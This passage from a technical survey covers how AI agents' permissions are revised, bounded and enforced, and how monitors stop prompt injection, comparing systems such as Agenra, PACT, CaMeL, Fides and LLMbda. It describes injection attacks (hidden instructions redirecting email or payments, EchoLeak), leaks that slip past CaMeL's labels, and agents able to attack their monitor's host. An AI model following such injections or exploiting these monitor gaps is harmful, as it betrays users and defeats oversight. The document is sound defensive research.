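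## Can permissions be revised without breaking work or allowing harm?

A revised policy can permit an effect that should stay forbidden, or stop a task that used to work. Even a single addition to a permission can cause both problems if permissions run out as an agent uses them. Shivakumar and colleagues show this with a task that must delete two objects, A and B, once each.

### A wider permission that blocks work

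The policy lists two single-use permissions. The first is to delete B and the second is to delete A. For every call, the monitor goes down the list and uses up the first matching permission that is still unused. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either object.

| Calls | Original policy | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both succeed: A uses the second permission and B the first | A uses the first permission, so B fails |
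| B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| A, then A | The second call fails | Both succeed, using one permission each |

A review of individual requests would miss the fault, because the new policy still permits each deletion on its own. A test run that happened to delete B first would also miss it.

Let $\mathrm{Adm}(P)$ be the set of call sequences, together with the services' replies, that the monitor admits from the start of a task under policy $P$. If $P'$ is the revised policy and $\mathrm{Bad}$ is the set of forbidden sequences, the two requirements are

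$$\text{safety:}\;\; \mathrm{Adm}(P') \cap \mathrm{Bad} = \emptyset \qquad\quad \text{preservation:}\;\; \mathrm{Adm}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{Adm}(P')$$

Neither implies the other, and small changes to the deletion policy produce all four combinations:

| Revision | Does all the old work survive? | Can the agent delete A twice? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two permissions | Yes | No |
| Add a second permission to delete A | Yes | Yes |
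| Remove the permission to delete A | No | No |
| Widen the first permission to A or B | No | Yes |

Shivakumar and colleagues also made 67 systematic changes to policies. Five allowed something forbidden, 22 lost useful work and two did both.

A cleverer way of choosing which permission to count an action against would fix the deletion example, since the monitor could count A against the second permission and keep the first for B, but it would not work in general. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent first deletes A. If it needs B next, the monitor should have counted A against the second permission, but if it needs C, it should have used the first. *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic* (Barth and Mitchell, 2006) identifies this problem in the licences that music players enforce. It proves that any method that counts actions against rights as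 they occur will sometimes refuse an action under a flexible licence that it allows under a stricter one. Its remedies are to accept only a well-behaved class of licences, or to let the player revise which rights its past actions counted against. Agenra, the system that Shivakumar and colleagues built, keeps the simple first-match rule and checks each revision instead.

### How Agenra certifies a revision

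The check compares the usage counters of the old and new policies through a simulation. This is a relation $R$ between old counters $u$ and new counters $u'$ that contains the starting pair and satisfies

$$(u,u') \in R \;\wedge\; u \xrightarrow{e} v \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \exists v':\; u' \xrightarrow{e} v' \;\wedge\; (v,v') \in R$$

where $u \xrightarrow{e} v$ means that the policy can charge effect $e$ and its counters then change from $u$ to $v$. Whenever the old policy can pay for an effect, so can the new one, and the counters remain related. By induction, every sequence that the old policy admits survives, whatever its length.

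The widened deletion policy has no such relation. Both policies start with counters $(0,0)$. Deleting A changes the old policy's counters to $(0,1)$ and the new policy's to $(1,0)$. The old policy then still allows deleting B, but the new one does not.

Three kinds of revision always have a simulation:

- raising a quota;
- adding a permission at the end of the list;
- swapping two neighbouring permissions, if no effect could ever match both.

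For a higher quota, the relation is that every permission has at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old. If the old policy charges permission $j$ for some effect, the new policy charges either $j$ or an earlier permission $k$. If it charges $j$, both policies lose one use of $j$ and the relation still holds. If it charges $k$, the old policy must have no uses of $k$ left, since it would otherwise have charged $k$ too. The relation therefore still holds after the new policy loses a use of $k$.

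An administrator can combine these steps. For example, a policy might have three single-use permissions: one for A or B, one for A or C, and one for D. Moving the permission for D to the front and doubling the quota of the permission for A or B preserves all the old work. Swapping the two permissions that cover A does not qualify, and Agenra rejects it.

For other revisions with finite quotas, a Python program searches for a relation and the proof-checking language Lean verifies it, so a mistake in the search cannot produce a false certificate. If the program finds no relation, the revision may still preserve all the work.

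In the report task, the monitor receives Alice's address only during the task, and the message could contain any text. The proofs therefore cover every address that the lookup might return and any content in fields that the permissions do not check. They also cover the monitor's other checks, such as where each value came from and whether a reviewer approved the call. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) analysed policies in changing environments. Agenra adds a complication, because a revision can change which permission a call uses up and therefore what the agent can do later.

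### What the tests found

Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of a four-permission policy. A separate program explored every admissible sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved the old work and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21, using the revision's structure for 16 and a relation checked in Lean for the other five. It certified none of the other 30, and in each case replaying a lost workflow confirmed the failure. Two of the certified revisions broke the separate safety rules. Since the researchers wrote the revisions themselves, the results do not show how many real changes Agenra could certify.

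The one real change tested came from Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps, which had raised its free agent's quota from five messages to ten. Agenra certified the increase. The certificate covers only successful messages within one quota period, because Dyad refunds failed messages and renews the quota over time, while Agenra does neither.

In the report task, raising the lookup quota to two lets the agent check Alice's address again before sending. Agenra certifies this change, but it also certifies raising the sending limit to two, which permits a second message if a reviewer approves it. Only a safety check can distinguish these revisions, so Agenra searches a finite model of the tools and the reviewer. The search found no forbidden delivery in any sequence of up to eight events when one send was allowed, but it found the second message when two were allowed. It took under a second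 for six events and about two and a half minutes for eight, so it suits only short workflows.

Tightening a policy can also preserve legitimate work. An early version of the report policy required a public message body but did not require Sanitize to have produced it. In trials with AI models, the agents proposed five messages that this version would have admitted even though Sanitize had not produced their bodies. Adding that requirement blocked all five and still allowed all six legitimate orders of work.

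In the same trials, planted instructions made an agent running the Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 attempts without a monitor, and in none with Agenra. A simpler monitor written by hand did equally well. Under attack, the agent completed only 5 of 20 tasks in each of the three set-ups.

### What the certificates assume

The preservation proof compares two runs of the same task, one under each policy, and assumes that the services, scanners and reviewers respond identically in both. For the result to hold, each call must finish before the next begins, nobody may reset the task, and the tools must perform only the effects that the application declared. The Python code around the Lean core must also be correct.

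A certificate also applies only to tasks that start under the new policy. If an administrator changes the policy during a task, the agent may still be working from the old version. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested this in multi-agent systems. Agents that used a stored copy of the policy broke the current one in 120 of 240 cases. When they reread the policy before proposing an action, they broke it once, and they supplied the permitted work in all 120 cases that called for it. Rejecting an out-of-date proposal and giving the agent one chance to repair it did not recover the permitted work.

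*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that two people must sign any change that loosens a live policy, while one person can tighten it immediately and notify others afterwards, on the grounds that refusing actions creates no new security risk. Tightening a policy can still stop legitimate work, so the paper also proposes tracking the effect on availability. To undo a faulty policy, the administrator republishes the previous rules under a new version number and revokes the credentials issued under the faulty one. Returning to the old number would mean accepting old versions again, which could revive revoked credentials.

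### When the agent changes under a fixed ceiling

The policy can stay the same while the agent changes, for instance by getting a new model or learning a new skill. The ceiling that Zhang and Zhang have the user set still limits its authority. If $B$ is the ceiling and the system proposes authority $P_t^{\mathrm{prop}}$ at time $t$, the agent receives at most

$$P_t = P_t^{\mathrm{prop}} \cap B$$

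Suppose a coding agent starts with permission to edit files and run tests, and its ceiling $B$ also includes uploading code to a shared project. After a series of successful tests, the system could let the agent upload code. However successful the agent is, the system could not let it release software to customers, because $B$ does not include that action.

The user also fixes a list, separate from the ceiling, of the kinds of change that leave the grant valid. If the provider replaces the agent's model and the list does not allow this, the monitor suspends the grant even though every effect is still below the ceiling, because this is no longer the agent the user approved.

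Some organisations expand an agent's autonomy in stages as it performs well. Such a scheme guarantees nothing if its last stage removes all limits and the agent can itself produce the evidence needed to advance. If there is a fixed limit on the agent's permissions, weak evidence such as a test pass rate still helps reduce ordinary mistakes.

Agents tend to accumulate permissions earned this way, so Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing those that an agent has stopped using. This usually reduces what the agent can do, but it does not improve the worst case, because the agent can earn them back. They do not resolve what happens when one agent becomes several.

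### Replacement, copying and rollback

Copying an agent can duplicate its budget, just as passing on a permission can. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two modified copies. If each copy inherits the same limit, together they can spend 200 units.

Their remedy is a shared ledger outside the agents' control, which applies the conservation rule for shared budgets to successive versions of an agent. Let $T$ be the total that the user granted, $c$ the amount that all versions of the agent have spent, and $b_g$ the amount left to active version $g$. The ledger maintains

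$$c + \sum_{g\;\text{active}} b_g \le T$$

An agent's successor receives at most the allowance the old version had left, and if an agent is copied, the copies divide what it had left. If the original has used 25 of its 100 units, two copies can share at most 75. The prototype also assigns each type of effect to only one copy.

The ledger stops the old version and activates its successors in a single transaction, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both old and new versions active. Zhu and Wang interrupted a replacement at 16 points, and after every restart the ledger showed either the complete old state or the complete new one. A new version also needs approval from someone its proposer does not control, so an agent cannot certify its own successor. Each version's record lists all its ancestors. Withdrawing authority from an ancestor blocks every later version that depends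 on it, including any that were offline at the time.

Rollback restores an earlier version of an agent, which may hold an approval that it has already used but has no record of using. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated service accepted such an approval again if it checked only the signature, while a service that kept its own record of used approvals refused it. Zhu and Wang therefore treat a restored version as a new agent, even if its code is unchanged. It needs fresh approval and receives only the remaining budget. Their guarantee depends on every protected effect passing through the ledger's checks. The prototype does not verify who is calling it, and the design has no rule for merging two copies.

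They compared this design with simpler rules on 32 cases of their own, 14 legitimate and 18 forbidden. Checking each new version separately against a fixed ceiling gave the right answer in 29 cases but missed the duplicated budget and two problems inherited from earlier versions. Requiring every new version to be identical to the old one blocked all 18 forbidden cases but also all 14 legitimate ones. The ledger classified every case correctly.

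*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It argues that rollback should follow the same rule against increasing authority as any other change.

An old version of an agent may also be unsafe because the rules have changed since it last ran. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) tested agents that modify themselves and keep an archive of past versions. After the researchers changed the authorisation rules, choosing a version by its past score led to an unsafe agent in 22 of 72 trials. When they checked each version against the current rules before deployment, none of the 72 final agents was unsafe, and all completed the permitted work.

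## Can a permitted action still carry out an attacker's wishes?

Permissions limit what an agent may do, but an attacker can still influence how the agent uses the permissions it has. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a webpage and email the summary to the user's boss. The page contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to Mallory instead, and the agent complies. It has permission to send mail, its credential is valid, and the call goes through the monitor. Tallam points out that this kind of attack can succeed even when authorisation is perfect, and that an agent nobody can trick may still read data it shouldn't.

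The monitor can catch the attack only if it can trace where the recipient's address came from. In the report task, Agenra's rules allow only an address from the directory. A general defence has to track the origin of every value.

### One rule for two messages

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, prove that a single decision about a whole call is too coarse. They compare two executions of a tool that sends a message:

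| Execution | Origin of the recipient | Origin of the body | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal task | User | Webpage | Allow |
| Attack | Webpage | Webpage | Refuse |

Let $\tau(r)$ and $\tau(b)$ be the trust levels of the recipient and the body. A whole-call monitor, as the paper defines it, bases its decision on the lowest trust level among the arguments, $\min(\tau(r), \tau(b))$. This minimum is the webpage's level in both executions, so the monitor must either allow both calls or refuse both. Refusing both blocks the user's task, and allowing both sends Mallory the summary. The proof does not cover monitors that use other information, such as a list of permitted recipients.

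Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, checks each argument separately. Every value $v$ carries a set of sources $O(v)$ and a trust level $\tau(v)$. From highest to lowest, the levels are trusted constants, the user's input, tool output and external content. A value made from two others keeps all their sources and takes the lower level:

$$O(v) = O(v_1) \cup O(v_2), \qquad \tau(v) = \min(\tau(v_1), \tau(v_2))$$

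A contract for each tool assigns every argument a role, with a minimum trust level $\tau_i^{\min}$ and a set of forbidden sources $F_i$. Recipients, file paths and web addresses are targets, which must come from the user or something more trusted. A message body is content, which may come from anywhere. The monitor allows a call only if

$$\tau(v_i) \ge \tau_i^{\min} \;\wedge\; O(v_i) \cap F_i = \emptyset \quad \text{for every argument } i$$

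The normal message passes, and the attack fails because its recipient came from the webpage.

The set of sources matters when a value passes through several tools. A tool that reformats text from a webpage may give its result the higher level "tool output", but the webpage stays in the set. In a controlled test, PACT stopped every attack when it tracked these sources and 80% when it didn't. With source tracking but no roles, it still stopped every attack but allowed only 40% of the legitimate work.

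In that test, the monitor received correct roles and origins. A deployed system has to infer them, and on 20 real MCP tools, PACT's software inferred 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins correctly. Mislabelling every target as content reduced security to 40%, while mislabelling all content as targets did not reduce security but cut completed work to 40%.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, PACT stopped every injection with the three strongest models tested, and agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, an earlier defence, they completed 28.9% to 30.9% at the same level of security. These results provide little evidence about security, because the same three models already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 injections without any defence. For two weaker models, PACT's security is 96.3% in the paper's text but 100% in its table.

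PACT cannot keep a false claim out of the summary, because the body is allowed to come from the page. It also cannot stop a model that picks a dangerous tool and fills in only trusted values.

### Integrity noninterference

Origin tracking approximates a property called integrity noninterference, which requires that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the protected outputs. Let $t$ be the trusted inputs, $u$ the untrusted inputs, and $S(t,u)$ the probability distribution of the protected outputs. A distribution is necessary because a language model may respond differently to the same input. The property is

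$$\forall t, u, u':\quad S(t,u) = S(t,u')$$

In the email task, the recipient is a protected output but the body is not. The message must go to the boss, whatever the webpage contains.

A monitor that watches one execution cannot enforce this directly, as Schneider showed for information flow, but it can enforce a stricter rule. It labels every value that untrusted data may have influenced and blocks the use of those values in protected arguments. The labels must also account for decisions based on untrusted data. If a program writes to Alice when a webpage contains "yes" and to Bob otherwise, the page's content determines the recipient, even though the user supplied both addresses. Systems that track this kind of influence also label the current point in the program, marking it as untrusted inside such a branch.

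Some systems accept a weaker guarantee than noninterference. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its monitor with noninterference but does not claim that the monitor satisfies it. The monitor tracks the origin of each argument and takes authority only from the user's authenticated request, so text the model generates cannot widen a permission. It also searches arguments for secrets in known encodings, but misses secrets that have been paraphrased or translated. In tests on eight benchmarks, the system had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and it reduced the share of work completed by at most three percentage points. The paper's full guarantee does not cover the version tested, because that version can restore a call that the origin check has blocked.

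Requiring noninterference for every tool call would rule out many useful tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contains. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not data-independent, because the agent has to read the list before it can choose its next action.

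### CaMeL and its leaks

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses the arguments and these records to allow or refuse the call.

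CaMeL's policies can treat a message's recipient differently from its body, although Fan and colleagues describe it as allowing or blocking whole tool calls. In their test of 17 scenarios, it allowed only a third of the legitimate actions, but this is weak evidence about the original CaMeL because they tested their own reimplementation of its mechanism.

CaMeL has no proof of noninterference, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in it. The first concerns a secret bank balance and a plan with these steps:

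1. Set `rich` and `tmp` to true.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, set `tmp` to false.
3. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is true, send an email to the attacker.

If the balance is high, step 2 changes `tmp` and the interpreter labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment in step 3, so `rich` stays true without a secret label and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `tmp` stays true, step 3 sets `rich` to false, and no email goes out. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is high from whether the email is sent. The same gap in tracking could let untrusted data determine a value that still has a trusted label.

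The second leak arises because the loop that retries failed plans runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker can collect the whole secret over repeated attempts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also identifies the choice of Python as a weakness, because its dynamic types and exceptions make a plan hard to analyse before running it.

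### Hiding data in variables

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps a single agent loop and labels the conversation itself. Once the conversation contains untrusted text, the policy blocks consequential calls. To keep untrusted text out of the conversation, Fides stores an untrusted result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. To use information from the contents, it can query a quarantined model, whose output must fit a fixed format such as yes or no.

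With suitable policies, Fides stopped all the injection attacks in AgentDojo. Under those policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, hiding data reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. In May, Microsoft (2026) added Fides to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

Fides has a noninterference theorem, but Garby and colleagues note that it covers only one fixed agent loop. Its guarantee for secrets also doesn't cover leaks through branches, like the one in the bank example.

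### A proof for every program

LLMbda is a small programming language in which every value and every conversation with a model has a label. A program can open a separate conversation for untrusted text and receive a labelled answer. If the model's answer is code, the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. The interpreter stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret, which prevents the first kind of leak found in CaMeL.

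Stopping can itself reveal something, so the theorem allows for it. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer should not learn about, and let $\mu$ and $\nu$ give the probability of each result $q$ that the observer could receive. These may add up to less than 1, and the missing probability, $\mathrm{div}$, is the chance that the run never finishes normally. The theorem implies

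$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)| \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu) + \mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}$$

If both runs always finish, the two distributions are identical. If each run fails to finish 10% of the time, the distributions can differ by at most 0.1.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including code the agent writes while running, and Lean has checked the proof. The theorems describe the same interpreter that calls the model. Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put checks in front of sensitive tools. The tools in the tests were simulated inside the language.

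Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first practises its plan in an artificial world, so error messages from real, untrusted data never influence the plan. The table gives the number of runs, out of 48 without an attack, in which the agent completed the task:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks always on | 36 | 31 |
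| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | 18 |

Randori also resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain, so planning before reading was generally enough to stop these attacks without labels. The comparison with CaMeL is also rough, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and the 95% confidence intervals extend about 19 to 27 percentage points either side of each rate.

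### When untrusted data may count as trusted

Randori's success depends partly on endorsement, which means relabelling an untrusted value as trusted. Without it, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Some tasks are impossible without endorsement. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a friend using the details on the friend's website, the account number has to come from an untrusted page.

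Endorsement is easiest to justify when the value can only be one of a few acceptable options. In Garby and colleagues' example, a quarantined model sorts an email into a fixed set of categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. With $n$ categories, the email's author can convey at most $\log_2 n$ bits and cannot insert any text. However, the number of bits does not measure the possible harm. Endorsing a one-bit choice between "approve the loan" and "reject the loan" would let the email's author decide the outcome. Every option must be one the user would accept from an attacker, and code outside the model must enforce the list.

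Something trusted has to check more open-ended values. PACT lets a designated procedure issue a certificate that excuses a value from one failed check, in one role only. For example, the procedure might confirm that an account number belongs to a known contact. The value's original sources stay on record.

Randori's planner writes its endorsements before the agent reads any outside data, so injected text cannot add one, but the planner may endorse too much. Both successful attacks on Randori involved a request to pay a bill as described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan endorsed whatever the file contained. Refusing to endorse the file blocks the attack but also prevents the agent from paying a genuine bill.

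A mistaken endorsement in LLMbda cannot expose secrets. LLMbda's labels record integrity and confidentiality separately. Endorsement changes only integrity, and Garby and colleagues prove that it leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

### What holds after the agent has read the attack

Someone has to decide on endorsements for each new task. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) replaces these decisions with a comparison between the real agent and a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model treats untrusted text only as data, never as instructions. Relative integrity requires that the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs and possibly different untrusted text, could do anything an attacker can make the real agent do.

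Formally, let $TE(\sigma)$ be the sequence of trusted inputs and effects in a completed run $\sigma$. Consider every run $\sigma$ of the real agent for which another run has the same trusted inputs but a different sequence. For each of these, the reference must have a run $\hat{\sigma}$ from a corresponding starting state with

$$TE(\hat{\sigma}) = TE(\sigma)$$

Dongol illustrates the definition with an agent that has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The reference makes one payment, to the payee and for the amount on the invoice.

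| Instruction hidden in the invoice | Could the reference do the same? | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Change the payee to Mallory | Yes, if the invoice named Mallory as payee | Holds |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | No, it never pays twice | Fails |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | No, it never deletes anything | Fails |

In the first case, the user still loses the money. Obeying the instruction got Mallory no more than a forged invoice would have, so the fault lies in a plan that accepts any payee. Limiting payments to a list of known payees would fix this, though an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

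A stronger remedy is a fence, which removes every tool an injection could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the tools are removed only after reading, the injection may act first. Dongol proves that the fence gives relative integrity for every plan in the model, provided no trusted input restores the tools. But the fence also stops the agent from paying a legitimate bill.

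Relative integrity does not cover leaks. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email made the assistant put the user's data in the web address of an image, which the user's program then fetched. The reference could fetch the same address if an honest email contained it, so relative integrity holds even though the data leaks. A companion property, relative security, requires every leak to be possible through the reference, and EchoLeak violates it.

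An attack can succeed even when both properties hold. Suppose a support agent uses a model to decide whether an email contains the customer's credential before it replies with order details. An attacker writes "you have verified me", and the model accepts this for any customer. Both properties hold because an honest customer could receive the same reply, and the reference also reveals whether a guessed credential is right. But no single email would obtain two different customers' details from the reference. The agent therefore fails Dongol's strictest property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects. The remedy is to have the model only extract the credential and have ordinary code compare it with the customer's.

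This weakness occurs in practice. In recorded runs of Tensor Trust, a game in which players guard accounts with prompts, the input "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts. Dongol selected these cases, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

The results assume that the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. For designs without a quarantined model, they also assume that each injection the agent obeys causes only one tool call and that the agent does not store the result. They do not cover an agent that makes a new plan after every reply.

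### Can a program verify intent?

An action can have acceptable origins and still not serve the user's purpose. Patil's delegation service tries to detect this by comparing each subtask with the user's original goal. It first rejects subtask descriptions that contain suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then classifies whether the subtask contradicts the goal. A final rule overrides a finding of contradiction if the description contains ordinary words such as "verify" and nothing suspicious.

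The off-the-shelf model detected 1.7% of malicious delegations. After Patil fine-tuned it on 190 examples of government delegations, it detected 88.3% (± 8.5 points). Patil repeatedly trained the model on four-fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest, so the test wording probably resembled the training wording. In a separate test with sophisticated paraphrases, the intent check detected only 3 of 23 attacks (13%). The fine-tuned model also flagged 12.3% of harmless delegations. The final rule removed these false alarms in Patil's benchmark, but attackers can also include the word "verify" in their delegations.

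Patil argues that no deterministic algorithm can classify the intent of free text without error. The argument relies partly on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Patil acknowledges that this is an analogy. The theorem does not prove anything about intent, because an English description is not a program and nobody has reduced one problem to the other.

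The better evidence is a set of eight ambiguous descriptions. One asks an agent to compile veteran outreach data for partner organisations, which could mean arranging community support or selling the data to insurers. A check that reads only this sentence must treat both cases alike. If it flags the sentence with probability $p$, then

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{false alarms}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{missed attacks}} = 1$$

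A deterministic check is the special case in which $p$ is 0 or 1. The argument therefore also applies to probabilistic checks, so using one does not solve the problem. The check needs more information, such as who the partner organisations are. Alternatively, the system can require agents to choose a purpose and recipient from fixed lists, which code can compare exactly. Patil's claim explicitly excludes such restricted languages. Even with fixed lists, the code compares only what the agent has declared, and a compromised agent can declare a false purpose.

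### Estimates inside fixed limits

Probabilistic checks are still useful if they can only refuse or delay an action. Like a caveat on a macaroon, an intent check used this way can only narrow what the deterministic rules allow. Its mistakes either block legitimate work or let through an action that those rules already permitted. If a favourable judgement could override a refusal by the rules, a mistake could also let through an action they forbid.

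False alarms limit how strict the check can be. Suppose one delegation in 1,000 is malicious, and the fine-tuned model's raw rates hold. Among 100,000 delegations, it would catch about 88 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 12,300 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. Refusing everything it flags would be impractical for routine work, but might be reasonable for a few irreversible actions.

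Patil combines the intent check with two deterministic ones, which restrict the calls an agent can make and the types of output it can return. On a benchmark of 516 scenarios, the deterministic checks alone stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of the harmless work. The intent check caught no additional attacks, although it could refuse some earlier, before the agent received a token. Patil designed both the system and the benchmark, including each type of attack, so that at least one of the checks could catch it. An attack that uses a permitted call, returns a permitted type of output and has a harmless-sounding description would pass all three checks.

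## What must be trusted for a guarantee to hold in the world?

In the report task, the monitor compares the message's recipient with Alice's address in the directory. If an attacker has changed the directory's entry, the monitor will follow its rules and still send the summary to the attacker. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge this and count the directory among the components their proofs assume to be correct.

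Every theorem about such systems depends on assumptions of this kind. Let $H_1, \dots, H_k$ be statements about particular components, such as "the directory returns the right address". Let $P$ be a security property and $\mathrm{Runs}(\alpha)$ the executions that are possible with agent $\alpha$. The theorems have the form

$$H_1 \wedge \dots \wedge H_k \;\Rightarrow\; \forall \alpha:\; \mathrm{Runs}(\alpha) \subseteq P$$

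The components described by the statements on the left make up the trusted base. If any of these statements is false, the theorem guarantees nothing. Replacing the directory or the mail tool could make one false, but none of them concerns the agent's model, instructions or goals.

### Four trusted bases

The table compares the assumptions behind AID-Guard (Tong et al.), Bounded Agents (Muruaga), Agenra (Shivakumar et al.) and OBPE (Millstone et al.).

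| System | Components that must behave as stated | What an attacker may control | Outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID-Guard | The approval screen and signing key; the code that interprets requests and policies; the store of current authority and its clock; the adapter that holds the credentials; each service's promises about retries | The agent, its subagents, the text they read and ordinary audit storage | Compromised hosts, undeclared routes, side channels such as timing |
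| Bounded Agents | The identity provider, the policy decision service, the gateway, the signed policy, the approval service and the audit store | Text that the agents read, and any one agent or tool server | Attacks that span several sessions |
| Agenra | The application's descriptions of tools and data; Sanitize, the scanners and the directory; the Python code around the Lean core; Lean's compiler | Text that influences the agent, and every call the agent proposes | Overlapping calls, hidden reads, timing |
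| OBPE | The platform that identifies the agent, the proxy, the connector, the data owner's policy and the service | The agent, its prompt, its arguments and the text that tools return | Timing, supply-chain attacks, working out the policy by probing it |

The damage from a fault depends on where it occurs. In AID-Guard, an attacker who steals the key that confirms the user's presence can fake that confirmation but cannot create a new approval. Stealing a key that certifies failed attempts could lead to a duplicate payment at one service. An attacker who controls the gateway or the store of current authority defeats the main guarantee. In OBPE, if the platform misidentified an agent, the agent could escape its own narrower policy, but the data owner's policy would still limit it.

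Agenra protects its own monitor only weakly. An agent cannot change the rules through the system's calls, but nothing isolates the monitor from other Python code in the same process, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that can run its own Python there.

Muruaga assumes the attacker can take over a tool server, but the theorem about forbidden pairs of actions offers little protection in that case. The theorem counts actions by type, and a hostile server could send data out in response to a call that the gateway classifies as a read.

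Another of Muruaga's theorems limits the damage an agent can do from its place in a delegation chain. The organisation gives every resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and sets a budget for the chain. Each agent inherits the budget that earlier agents have left unused, and can reach only permitted resources whose score fits within it. The set of reachable resources therefore cannot grow from one agent to the next. The proof takes the scores as given, so if someone scores a customer database too low, agents that should never have access to it may still be able to reach it.

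All four systems also require trust in whoever writes the policy. Agenra's main policy for the report task requires the message to come from Sanitize but does not restrict what the agent gives to Sanitize, so an agent could run Sanitize on an attacker's text and send Alice the result. Shivakumar and colleagues found that also requiring Sanitize's input to come from the private report blocks this and still allows all six legitimate orders of work.

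No guarantee holds if the agent breaks into the trusted components. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models found their own way through a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route in. However, the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the attacker a head start. The test did not involve any of these monitors, but an operator can no longer assume that an agent lacks the skill to attack the machine its monitor runs on.

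### A proof with every call

Ciliberto and colleagues set out their assumptions in more detail than the other four papers do, and they distinguish what a system records from what is true outside it. In their design, PC2, two parties write a contract in a formal language. The agent that does the work runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that also holds the money and documents involved. The Airlock itself determines what the proof accompanying each call must establish, and it checks that proof. Before signing, both parties verify which software the Airlock is running.

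In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

- commitments, including fees, total at most €2,000;
- the passport goes only to the designated consulate;
- every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model and prompt that both parties chose at signing.

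The Airlock holds a separate €300 for the agency. It pays this out when the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. The family does not have to approve the payment, so it cannot withhold money that the agency has earned. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

The paper follows one session under this contract. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to prove is false and the Airlock refuses the call. The agent requests a rating, receives a 5, asks again and receives the same recorded 5. It then books another hotel, rated 8, for €900. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock refuses because that address is not the consulate's. The Airlock does not have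 to detect the conflict of interest or the prompt injection to refuse these actions.

### What the agent has to prove

Each tool $T$ has a model, $D_T(i, s, s')$, which contains every state $s'$ that may occur during a call with input $i$ from state $s$. A state here means the facts that the contract tracks, such as the total committed so far. The model has to include failures, intermediate states and outside changes during the call, such as new mail or a cancelled booking. If $C(s)$ means that state $s$ obeys the clauses, a call is admissible from $s$ when

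$$\mathcal{A}_T(i,s) \;:=\; \big(\exists s':\; D_T(i,s,s')\big) \;\wedge\; \big(\forall s':\; D_T(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big)$$

The second part requires every possible state to obey the contract. Without the first part, a call that the model did not cover at all would pass because there would be no states to check.

The agent may not see the whole state. In the travel contract, the contents of the passport are hidden from it. The proof must therefore cover every state that fits the agent's view $v$. With $\Sigma_{\mathrm{act}}$ as the set of states in which the contract is active, the agent's obligation is to prove

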